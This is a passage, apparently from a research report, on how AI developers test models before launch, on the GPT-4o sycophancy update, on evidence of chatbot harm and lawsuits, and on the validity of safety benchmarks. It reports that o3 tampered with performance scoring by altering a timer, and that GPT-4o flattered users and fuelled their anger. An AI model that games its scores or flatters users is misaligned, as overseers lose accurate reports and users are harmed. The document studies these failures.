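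Automation should at least make it easy to test large samples. Yet in the safety document for o3 and the smaller o4-mini, OpenAI (2025) reports a refusal test with only 30 prompts in one category, extremist propaganda. o3 gave no unsafe answers to them. By the rule of three, which divides three by the number of trials, the upper bound on the failure rate for such prompts is about 10%. An extra week of testing with the same prompts would not have changed that bound, but 270 more prompts without a failure would have lowered it to 1%.

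Tests of what a model can do are different, because they take skilled people and repeated attempts. In 2024, METR, a research nonprofit that assesses whether AI systems could pose catastrophic risks, had about ten days to test an earlier OpenAI model, o1. Many of o1's failures looked fixable, and small changes to the software through which it worked raised its performance substantially. METR did not have enough time to determine which failures were real limits of the model, so it could not put a confident upper bound on o1's abilities. Similarly, TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025) reports that testers found some of GPT-4's dangers only after two months.

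METR tested o3 and o4-mini over 15 days. According to OpenAI, it worked with earlier checkpoints and saw a subset of OpenAI's internal results. METR detected o3 trying to cheat in about 1% of all task attempts. In one exercise, the model had to make a piece of code run faster. In 5 of 24 runs, o3 successfully tampered with the scoring, for example by altering the timer so that it recorded an impossibly short time. Anyone who read only the scores would have overestimated o3's skill. METR did not consider o3 a significant catastrophic risk. But according to OpenAI's summary of its report, METR cautioned that testing a model only after training has finished supports limited assurances, no matter how long the testers have.

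### How far the accounts establish a trend

Eight people's accounts are enough to establish that some testers had only days to run their tests, especially since OpenAI responded by defending its methods. They are weaker evidence about testing as a whole, because people who are unhappy with a company's safety work are more likely to talk to a reporter, and nobody outside can tell how many of their colleagues thought the time was sufficient. The many later articles mostly retold the Financial Times story, so they do not corroborate it.

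Some of the difference between GPT-4's six months and the "days" of 2025 may also come from what people were counting. The six months covered all the safety work after training, not just the tests, while the "days" were the time that particular evaluators had with a model.

A better series would record when each group of testers received each model, which version they had, and when the company fixed the launch date. Public figures of this kind are scattered. For METR alone they run as follows:

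| Model | METR's time |
|---|---|
| o1 (2024) | about 10 days |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | an earlier checkpoint, one week before release |
| o3 and o4-mini (April 2025) | 15 days |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) | 10 business days |

The GPT-4.5 figure comes from METR's own notice, and the last one comes from METR's (2026) summary of its Claude evaluation. These windows are short but do not shrink over time. Together with the single week that OpenAI spent on GPT-4o's framework tests in 2024, they look more like a sharp fall after GPT-4 and then a plateau than a steady decline. That reading rests on a few data points, most of them about one outside group, and it could easily be wrong about the companies' own testing. A constant window may also allow less testing over time, since longer and harder tasks take testers longer to build and check.

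### Gemini 2.5 Pro and its late report

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as a "preview" in late March 2025 and advertised it as the leader on common benchmarks. But the company published no model card, the document that describes how a company built and tested a model. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, pointed out that Google had promised such reports three times: at the White House in July 2023, under a G7 code of conduct that October, and at the Seoul summit in 2024. A spokesperson said on April 2 that Google had tested the model before release and that documentation was coming.

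Google published a six-page model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro in mid-April, three weeks after releasing the model. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called it "meager". According to *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025), he saw two possible explanations. Google might not have finished its safety tests when it released the model, or it might have finished them and adopted a policy of withholding the results until the model left preview. Google called the suggestion that it had broken its commitments "inaccurate" and said it would publish a fuller technical report with the final version.

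That longer report came in late June. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of a breach of trust (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). They asked the company to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish safety results on a set timetable, and to name outside testers and give the exact dates of their work. Google DeepMind replied that it was keeping its commitments and that outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute, had checked Gemini 2.5.

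The delay clearly shows that Google disclosed late, but not that it tested late, because Bankston's two explanations would have looked the same from outside. That ambiguity is itself harmful, because a test whose date and results are secret does little to reassure a rival. OpenAI also published the safety document for its Deep Research product weeks after launch, and it issued none for GPT-4.1, saying the model was "not a frontier model".

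### OpenAI's clause about its rivals

The new Preparedness Framework also dealt with competition directly. Suppose another developer releases a system that crosses one of OpenAI's two capability thresholds, High or Critical, without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" this, it may lower the safeguards it requires of itself in that area, on three conditions:

- it judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
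- it announces the change publicly;
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

The argument for this is reasonable. If a rival's model will help anyone make a known biological weapon, a malicious user whom OpenAI turns away can use that model instead, so OpenAI's safeguards prevent less harm than before. The last condition is meant to avoid what the framework calls "a race to the bottom on safety", and it does set a minimum for OpenAI's safeguards, but the least careful developer with a comparable model determines that minimum.

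The first condition is hard to apply. OpenAI would have to estimate how much risk its weaker safeguards add to a world that already contains the rival's model, and the field cannot measure that kind of quantity well. OpenAI would also be making the estimate while losing customers to the rival. Its promise to relax its safeguards in response reduces the damage to reputation that a careless rival would otherwise suffer.

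The clause matters because in it a leading developer openly states that its precautions may depend on what its rivals do. It does not explain the short tests of o3, since it concerns safeguards rather than the length of testing, and OpenAI had found that neither o3 nor o4-mini reached the High threshold.

### An update that flattered its users

Nine days after o3 came out, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The update made it markedly more sycophantic, or inclined to flatter and agree with users. The model also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the failure to too much focus on short-term feedback. The programmer Simon Willison found it "relatively thin", but compared the longer second one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*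 (2025), to a good engineering report on a service failure (Willison, 2025). The second explanation makes this one of the best-documented failures of a launch process in the industry, though OpenAI is the only source.

The fault began in training. In the last stage, the model writes answers to prompts, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals reflect, for example, whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

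Some invented numbers show how that can happen. A user asks about a poor business plan, and the model can give a frank answer or a flattering one. The main signal scores the frank answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.6. Users' ratings score them 0.5 and 0.9. If ratings carry a weight *w* and the main signal carries the rest, training favours flattery when

0.6(1 − *w*) + 0.9*w* > 0.8(1 − *w*) + 0.5*w*,

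which is true once *w* exceeds one third. Suppose *w* starts at 20% and two separate changes each add 8 points. Either change alone leaves it at 28%, and the frank answer still wins. Together they raise it to 36%, and the flattering answer wins. A team that tested each change separately would find nothing wrong.

The combined model generally did well in OpenAI's automated "offline" tests, including those of behaviour. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the model to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of users on the existing version. The users given the new model seemed to like it. Staff who specialise in model behaviour also talked with it at length, in sessions the company informally calls "vibe checks", and some said it felt slightly off. They were mostly concerned about its tone and style, and did not name sycophancy as the problem.

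No launch test measured sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time, and its published rules for model behaviour already discouraged it. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but this work was not yet part of the launch process. The tests that could block a release dealt mainly with malicious users, and also with some high-stakes subjects such as suicide. The Preparedness Framework did not provide another check. It covered an incremental update only if the model's abilities had risen unexpectedly. Its new version had also just dropped persuasion from the risks it tracked, because persuasion did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm, which starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

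OpenAI chose to trust the favourable numbers over the unease of a few experts, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone on Friday. Users complained, and by Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT gives the model, which reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, so many people may have used the flattering model in those few days. OpenAI reported no injury from it in either of its accounts, and the claims in later lawsuits over GPT-4o need separate evidence.

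### What more time could have caught

Running the same tests for longer would probably not have stopped the update. The A/B test measured whether users liked the model, and OpenAI had just trained the model partly on whether users liked its answers. A fault that pleases people in the moment raises the model's score on such a test. Doubling the number of users would have given OpenAI a more precise estimate of user approval, which was the wrong thing to measure, and more confidence in going ahead.

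Longer testing might still have helped in two ways, but only if someone had used the extra time to ask a new question. OpenAI concedes that it did not fully account for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time, and an A/B test that followed the same users for a couple of months might have found that they tired of the praise or came to depend on it. The expert testers might also have worked out what was bothering them if they had been given another week and told to find out.

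Overruling the testers was less clearly unreasonable than OpenAI's apology suggests. Experts may feel that something is slightly off about many updates that turn out to be fine. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 5% of updates have a serious fault, and that testers are uneasy about 80% of the faulty ones and 30% of the sound ones. Only about one in eight of the updates that made testers uneasy would then have a serious fault, and a company that cancelled them all would mostly be cancelling good ones. Good user ratings would hardly lower that chance of a fault, though, because flattering models get good ratings too.

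A one-in-eight chance of a serious fault is a very good reason to postpone an update, though a poor reason to abandon it. OpenAI describes its decision as whether to withhold the update because of subjective impressions, but it could also have waited while the testers wrote a few dozen prompts to pin down what they disliked. A few days might have mattered most at this stage, when pressure to launch would also do the most harm. But neither account includes how long the review took or whether a deadline or a competitor influenced the decision, so the case cannot show that OpenAI was in a hurry.

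Commercial incentives could have contributed even without time pressure. A company that depends on its users' approval has good reason to train its models for approval and to count approval as success. Here that preference for approval shaped both the model and the test, so giving the testers six months would not have removed the bias.

OpenAI's announced remedies fit this diagnosis. The company said it would add tests for sycophancy to the launch process and treat faults such as deception or a bad personality as grounds for stopping a launch, even when the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B results were good. It would also give more weight to hands-on testing and announce even small updates, along with their known limitations. Only one measure, an "alpha" phase for volunteers that it planned to use in some cases, clearly added a stage before release. Outsiders would have trouble telling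 whether the company kept these promises.

In its reply about checkpoints, OpenAI had called its test versions nearly identical to the final models. Two weeks later, it released a version of GPT-4o that had modest training changes and passed the same kinds of test as its predecessor, but behaved quite differently. Abilities such as biological knowledge may change less between versions than personality does. Still, "nearly identical" is reassuring only if someone has measured the trait in question on both versions.

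The episode is mixed evidence for OpenAI's argument for learning from real use, which the company also makes in *How we think about safety and alignment*. Ordinary users found in a weekend what the tests had missed, but only after OpenAI had released the model to everyone. The small trial beforehand was a staged release, which is meant to catch such faults while few people are exposed, and its result counted in favour of launching.

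## What is known about harm from deployed systems, 2025 and 2026

OpenAI reported no injury from the April 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter users, but a company has few ways to learn of one. If a user falls ill or dies, the messages stop, which looks the same in the company's records as a user losing interest. Most of the evidence about harm from chatbots therefore comes from lawsuits, scans of conversations and studies of volunteers.

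### What OpenAI found in its users' conversations

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* that about 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of a mental-health emergency involving psychosis (losing touch with reality) or mania (extreme energy and poor judgement). About 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI also estimated that 0.15% show signs of unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

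ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025). Of that total, the shares come to about 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million with signs of suicidal planning. Some people are in both groups, so adding the figures would count them twice.

Weekly figures also give little indication of how many people show these signs over a year. The annual total would be 1.2 million if the same people showed them every week, and about 62 million if they were different people each week.

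These are estimates of how many people in distress use ChatGPT. They don't measure how many people ChatGPT has harmed, since someone who mentions a suicidal plan may have had it for years, and the conversation may have helped.

The figures are uncertain even as a count of distress, because a fairly accurate detector of a rare condition can flag mostly people who don't have it. In a hypothetical example, a chatbot has a million users, 1,000 of them in crisis, and a detector catches 90% of those in crisis and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It flags 900 people who are in crisis and 9,990 who are not.

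| | In crisis | Not in crisis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 900 | 9,990 | 10,890 |
| **Not flagged** | 100 | 989,010 | 989,110 |
| **Total** | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only about 8% of the flagged users are in crisis, and the detector flags eleven times as many people as are in crisis. The company can correct for this by subtracting the false alarms it expects, but only if it knows the false-alarm rate very precisely. If the true rate is 1% and the company assumes 0.9%, it will estimate that about 2,100 people are in crisis, double the true number, and if it assumes 1.1%, it will estimate that nobody is.

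OpenAI makes the same point using a rare disease as its example, and warns that its estimates may change materially. A detector that wrongly flagged 1% of users could not produce an estimate of 0.07% unless false alarms were corrected for, so OpenAI's real method must either make that correction or produce far fewer false alarms than the invented detector. But the company did not publish its error rates. The true figures could be lower because of false alarms, or higher because some people in crisis never mention it to a chatbot.

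OpenAI also reported that a new version of GPT-5 handled these conversations better. In a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, automated graders rated 91% of its answers as meeting the company's guidelines, up from 77% for the previous version. Clinicians judged that it gave 52% fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o, although they agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time across the mental-health tests.

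The *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that OpenAI built its mental-health tests around cases its models were handling badly, so the error rates do not represent ordinary use. Multiplying the remaining 9% by 1.2 million people would therefore be a mistake. The tests also measure only the chatbot's answers, not what happened to the people who received them.

### A four-week trial with 981 people

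*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 981 adults were asked to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Seven of the researchers were at MIT and four were at OpenAI.

The researchers randomly assigned each person a way to chat (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice) and a type of topic. The topic was anything the person liked, a daily personal question (such as what they were most grateful for) or a daily impersonal one (such as how historical events shaped technology). At the end, the researchers measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and "problematic use", meaning compulsive use with bad consequences.

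The most widely applicable finding is that people who used the chatbot for longer each day were lonelier at the end of the month, socialised less, depended on it more and had more problematic use. This is only a correlation, because participants chose how long to talk. The researchers adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but that only partly solves the problem because it doesn't account for events during the month. For example, someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have talked to ChatGPT more and become lonelier because of the breakup.

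Across all participants, loneliness and socialising both fell slightly during the month. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so holidays or the season could explain both changes, as Fang and colleagues acknowledge.

The random assignment allows stronger conclusions about voice and topic. Among people with the same daily use, those using either voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent than those using text, though the advantage faded with heavier use. Personal questions led to slightly more loneliness but less dependence than free conversation. The differences in loneliness were tiny, with coefficients of 0.03 to 0.04 on a scale from 1 to 4.

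Comparing people "at the same amount of daily use" weakens even these results. People used the engaging voice for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text. Someone who types for six minutes a day is unusually keen for a text user, while six minutes is ordinary for the engaging voice. Matching people by time therefore compares different sorts of people, which random assignment should have prevented. The trial's cleanest finding is that people spent about 42% longer with the engaging voice than with text.

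Use in the trial was also fairly light. The heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes a day, and most participants had never used a companion chatbot, one designed to act as a friend or partner. Researchers also could not learn much about rare emergencies from a trial of this size. Even if none of the 981 people had suffered a crisis, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.3% on the crisis rate, or 2.4 million of 800 million users.

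### Short-term relief and longer-term use

Later research has found benefits as well as harms. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reviews experiments in which talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness for a while, apparently because people felt heard. It helped more than watching YouTube or writing in a journal, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. In another study, texting daily with a randomly assigned person reduced loneliness more than texting with a chatbot, but the human pairs had first met briefly face to face.

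The review also describes a six-week study in which college students assigned a wellness companion reported better emotional and general well-being than those who were not. The OpenAI and MIT trial had no such comparison group. However, an app designed for well-being may not be typical of what people use.

Studies of prolonged use of AI companions are less encouraging. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) finds that sustained use predicts lower well-being through reduced contact with other people. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) discusses a quasi-experiment, a comparison without random assignment, in which several kinds of distressed expression increased among users of AI companions. The same users also described emotional support and a chance to rehearse social situations. The paper cites other work in which people with fewer offline friends were more likely to use a chatbot mainly for company,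 and this use was associated with lower well-being.

These findings are compatible because talking to a chatbot can relieve loneliness in the short term, while regular use can leave people with fewer friends over time. But loneliness also leads people to use chatbots, so studies of people who chose to use them can overstate the long-term harm.

A chatbot's average effect can also hide harm to a minority of users. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) cites evidence that the effects vary with age, patterns of use and how people form close attachments, and that heavy, dependent use may be worst for those who already have little human support. Suppose, hypothetically, that 95% of users gain one point on a well-being scale and 5% lose 19. The average change is zero, so researchers who looked only at the average would conclude that the chatbot had no effect.

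### Raine v. OpenAI

Lawsuits describe individual cases in more detail than research trials can. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. In August his parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025).

Adam began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and later confided in it. His parents allege that the chatbot, running on GPT-4o, encouraged his suicidal thoughts, gave him information about methods and discouraged him from telling his family. They also allege that OpenAI's monitoring system repeatedly flagged his messages and that nobody acted on the warnings. Their lawyers said they would prove that OpenAI rushed the chatbot to market (Arshad, 2025, *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son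 to kill himself*).

OpenAI denied responsibility in November. It argued in a court filing that a full reading of the conversations shows the death "was not caused by ChatGPT", as quoted in Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The company said the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it about suicidal thoughts that began several years before he used it. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) adds that the complaint used selected portions of the chats, and that the company gave the court the transcripts under seal.

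The chatbot could have directed Adam to seek help 100 times and still have done what his parents allege in their lawsuit. A test that grades each answer separately would count 100 good answers and fewer bad ones, so the chatbot might get a high score even if the bad answers came at the worst moments.

The case also bears on launch pressure, though less directly than the lawyers suggest. OpenAI's rushed week of framework tests for GPT-4o covered other dangers, such as weapons and cyberattacks. Adam died 11 months after the launch, following months of conversation. Longer testing would have helped only if it had included simulated long conversations with a distressed teenager. In February 2026, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* described new tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health. If the allegation about the flagged messages is true, however, OpenAI's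 systems had the relevant warning while Adam was still alive, and the failure was in how the company responded to it.

### Rulings and later lawsuits

On February 3, 2026, a judge joined the Raine case with 11 others and paused all 12 until a single judge could take over, according to the order in San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). OpenAI had supported combining the cases, and Adam's father had opposed it. Some of the other cases also concern suicides, and others were brought by people who allege psychological injury. The plaintiffs in the original petition blame features such as ChatGPT's memory of personal details, its humanlike manner, its tendency to agree and its constant availability.

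On August 4, Judge Ethan Schulman approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers in the combined case (MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026)). He had not yet decided whether ChatGPT caused any of the deaths.

Rulings elsewhere have not settled that question either:

- In an earlier case over a teenager's death, against the companion service Character.AI, a federal judge let most of the claims proceed and rejected a free-speech defence, as Bloomberg Government reported. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle that case and several others. A settlement doesn't establish what caused a death.
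- In April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a suit alleging that ChatGPT played a role in a man's killing of his mother and himself. The ruling, covered in Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026), concerned the overlap with cases in state courts.
- The same month, a California judge ordered OpenAI to keep a man's account blocked for several weeks. His former girlfriend alleged that ChatGPT had fuelled his delusions about her (Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026)). This was a temporary precaution, issued before a full hearing.

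On October 14, 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, and four more individual cases arrived in San Francisco the same day. Florida had sued in June. The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety while its products were harmful, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The states also accuse it of moving from one release to the next without enough testing.

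The states may have an easier task than the families, because a state can often win a case about misleading claims without proving that the product caused a particular death. The lawsuits could force OpenAI to hand over records of what it tested and when, and what its staff thought of the results. Those records would be better evidence about launch pressure than anything now public.

Lawsuits are a poor guide to how common such harm is. Families sue when they find the conversations, suspect the chatbot and can get a lawyer, and lawyers prefer strong cases. Lawsuits also don't show how often chatbots talk people out of suicide, because those people have no reason to sue.

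### Cause, aggravation or attraction

A chatbot might start a crisis in someone who was well, worsen an existing crisis, or simply attract people already in one. All three would produce distressing transcripts, and each could be true of different users.

OpenAI's point about Adam Raine's earlier suicidal thoughts is evidence against the claim that ChatGPT started his crisis, but ChatGPT could still have made it worse. California courts generally ask whether a defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, so OpenAI could be liable even if ChatGPT was not the only cause.

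The order of events could help show whether chatbots mainly attract people already in crisis, since symptoms should then usually come before heavy use. If chatbots worsen crises, heavy users should deteriorate faster than similar people who use them less. Testing these predictions would require medical histories as well as chat records, and few researchers have both.

The base rate, meaning how often the harm would happen anyway, makes the problem harder. About 720,000 people die by suicide each year, according to the World Health Organization, or roughly nine in every 100,000 people. If ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users died by suicide at that rate, about 72,000 of them would die each year even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone. Some of those people would have discussed their plans with ChatGPT, and some of the transcripts would look terrible. The 72,000 figure is only a rough guide,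 because ChatGPT's users are not a cross-section of humanity.

If ChatGPT raised this rate by 1%, 720 more people would die each year. A one-year trial would need about 1.7 billion people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting that increase at the usual level of statistical significance. Detecting a 10% increase would take about 17 million in each group. A reduction would be just as hard to detect, so ChatGPT could be preventing hundreds of deaths a year without anyone being able to show it.

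Researchers therefore have to study more common outcomes, such as suicidal thoughts or contact with a crisis line. OpenAI is well placed to do this because it could release a new model to randomly chosen users first, then compare how often signs of crisis appear or worsen in users with and without the new model. The result would still depend on OpenAI's detector for these signs, but errors that affected both groups equally would matter less than they do in a single estimate.

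### How risk builds up over a long conversation

Even if a chatbot rarely gives dangerous answers, the chance of at least one can become large over a long conversation. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer one time in 100 when someone in crisis asks for reassurance, and that the answers are independent. Over 200 such requests, the chance of at least one dangerous answer is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%.

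In real conversations, a chatbot bases each reply on the earlier exchange, so an answer that supports a delusion becomes part of the input for the next. The user may also become more confident in the belief and ask more leading questions. In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations.

Two months later, OpenAI reported that its latest models remained more than 95% reliable on a set of difficult long conversations, but did not say whether this referred to whole conversations or individual answers. If 95% of conversations succeed, one in 20 would fail. If 95% of answers succeed, and failures are independent, a conversation with 50 answers would have an 8% chance of containing no failure.

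Tests of long conversations can measure how a chatbot's answers change, but the "user" in these tests is usually a script or another AI model. Closing the part of the evaluation gap that concerns how people change over several months will require following real users.

### The argument that the harms are rare

OpenAI describes conversations that raise these concerns as extremely rare. It estimates that more than 99.8% of weekly users show no explicit signs of suicidal planning, and many of the remainder would have been in distress even without a chatbot.

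Each week, more than a million people send messages that may indicate suicidal thoughts to a chatbot that is free and available at any hour. In a survey described in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, 12% of 1,060 teenagers used AI companions for emotional or mental-health support. Fang and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that chatbots can reduce loneliness and help prevent suicide. If most people in crisis get a decent answer and a crisis line number, a rule that made chatbots refuse to discuss suicide could do more harm than good.

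This is a serious argument against banning such conversations, but a weaker one for leaving the product unchanged, since a company can keep the benefits while fixing the failures, as OpenAI says it has been doing. Among 800 million users, a low rate per user can still produce a large total.

Based on the evidence so far, chatbots probably cause most people little psychological harm, and plausibly cause a small number of people severe harm. The evidence is much too thin to estimate that number, or how many people chatbots help.

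### Who used AI in the autumn 2026 cyberattacks?

Investigators of suspected misuse often can't tell whether AI was involved. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that security analyses by AI companies provided growing evidence of AI use in real cyberattacks. They also noted that AI-generated scams and abusive images were well documented, but that systematic data on how common or severe they were remained limited.

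On November 24, 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. The agency judged that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all those it had seen.

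According to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026), Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, or about 52 a day. In the spring, it received fewer than 200 a month, or fewer than seven a day.

An increase this large is probably not due to chance. But many of the Japanese breaches are only suspected of involving AI, and one attack can produce many reports. If a thief broke into a company that handled payroll for 300 others, all 300 might file one. Reports can also rise because victims have become more alert. Measuring how much of the rise is due to AI would require counting separate attacks and identifying the tools the attackers used.

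Victims of cyberattacks rarely have evidence that the attacker used AI. Their records show which machines the attacker reached and how quickly, and extreme speed or many simultaneous attempts may suggest an AI agent. But ordinary automated tools are also fast, and a skilled human can write the same malicious code as a model.

The developer of a model has better evidence of misuse because its servers hold the attacker's requests. But it can see only the misuse of its own service, and resold access can hide who is behind an account. If attackers run an open model on their own computers, the developer has no record. The published evidence therefore probably overrepresents companies that monitor their users and disclose what they find.

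Even proof that an attacker used AI would not show how much difference it made. The British assessment suggests that AI mainly made attacks cheaper and faster. Cheaper attacks can do great damage if they make it worthwhile for criminals to attack small hospitals or firms they used to ignore. To measure this effect, investigators would need to estimate how many attacks would have happened without AI.

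### Counting incidents

The AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident monitor collect reports of AI harms, mostly from the news. They help show what can go wrong, but they mostly record what journalists notice, so a strange or tragic story about a famous chatbot is more likely to appear than a hundred wrong answers about medication.

Governments have begun to require developers to report serious incidents. California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI that took effect in January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Such incidents include injury caused by loss of control over a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. One person's suicide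 after months of ordinary conversation with a model would not obviously qualify. The state is due to publish anonymised summaries of these reports from 2027.

The European Union's definition of a serious incident is wider. It includes a death or serious harm to someone's health that an AI system led to "directly or indirectly". Developers of the most capable models must report such incidents to the EU's AI Office, and the code of practice allows them up to ten days to report a death. But reporting still depends on a judgment about causation, so a developer that believes its chatbot did not contribute to a death has grounds for not reporting it.

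A separate California law on companion chatbots will require operators to report, from July 2027, how often they referred users to crisis services. An increase would be hard to interpret, because it could mean that more users were in crisis or that the chatbots had become better at recognising crises.

Calculating a rate of harm from these counts requires data on how much people use the systems. ChatGPT grew from about 500 million weekly users in spring 2025 to more than 900 million in February 2026. Even if the risk to each user had stayed the same, incidents would have risen by about 80%, and a reader of the database might have concluded that the product was becoming more dangerous.

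Comparisons between products have the same problem. Suppose a chatbot has 800 million users and 40 reported incidents, and a companion service has 20 million users and 10 reported incidents. The chatbot has four times as many incidents, but the companion service has ten times as many per user. Fang and colleagues cite a figure that users spend four times as long with companion services as with ChatGPT. If that ratio holds here, the companion service's rate per hour of use is only two and a half times the chatbot's. These comparisons assume that the same share of incidents is reported for both products.

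Developers already have the missing monthly totals of users, conversations and hours. They could publish these alongside their serious incidents without revealing anyone's messages, but neither SB 53 nor the EU rules require them to.

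## Whether safety tests measure what they claim to, 2025 and 2026

Because harm from released AI systems is hard to count, companies rely heavily on pre-release tests when deciding whether to launch. OpenAI released its flattering update partly because none of its launch tests measured flattery. Often a relevant test does exist, but a good score on a test of "harmlessness" may not be evidence that a chatbot is harmless. A test has what psychologists call construct validity if it measures the quality it is supposed to measure. A construct is an abstract quality, such as intelligence or harmlessness, that nobody can observe directly, so testers have to measure something observable in its place.

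### From "harmless" to a release decision

Suppose a company wants to show that its new chatbot is harmless. The details are invented, but most safety benchmarks follow the same four steps.

| Step | What the company does | How the inference can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | Defines "harmless" as giving no help with dangerous acts | The definition omits flattery, bad medical advice and emotional dependence |
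| Questions | Writes 500 dangerous requests | Real users may use other words, or talk for weeks |
| Score | Finds that the chatbot refuses 98% of them | The grader may miss a reply that begins with a refusal and then helps anyway |
| Claim | Announces that the chatbot is safe for the public | Refusing may not prevent harm, and may sometimes cause it |

The last failure is easy to overlook because a chatbot that refuses to answer looks harmless on this test. But a parent who asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix needs an answer, and a refusal leaves them less safe.

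In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined whether 445 benchmarks from leading conferences on machine learning and language technology measure what they claim to. Twenty-nine specialists read the papers. They found that 78.2% of the benchmarks defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, so only about 41% of all the benchmarks had a widely agreed definition. The paper gives harmlessness as an example of a contested concept. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

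Most of these benchmarks measure abilities such as reasoning or coding, so the percentages may not hold for safety tests. Agreement between reviewers also averaged only 0.52 on 46 papers that two people read, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. A benchmark that uses a contested term such as "harmless" can still be sound if it states which meaning it uses and nobody quotes its score as if it covered the others.

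Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) examined 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 81% test only for risks that researchers had already identified. For 79%, the main or only result is a pass rate, which counts a rude answer and a lethal one as equal failures. Only 36 benchmarks distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for their levels.

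Pass rates also don't reflect how often people make each kind of request. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of requests that a model fails to refuse by the share of real conversations that contain such requests. In one benchmark, Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 95.1% of those involving hate or toxicity, so its failure rate was about twice as high for the second group. Hateful or toxic requests were also nearly three times as common in a public collection of real chats, which makes the estimated exposure about six times as high, at 7 in 100,000 queries compared with 1 in 100,000. (The paper's results for violence and sexual content fit its formula only if the two prevalences are swapped, so the table probably contains an error.) This calculation improves on a refusal rate alone, but it leaves out severity, and one answer that helps someone hurt themselves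 may matter more than many insults.

### What a model says and what an agent does

Many safety tests are questionnaires. The tester describes a situation and asks the model what it would do, often with a choice of answers. One item casts the model as a babysitter who can either expose the child to something potentially lethal or keep the child safe and entertained. Any capable model can identify the answer the tester wants.

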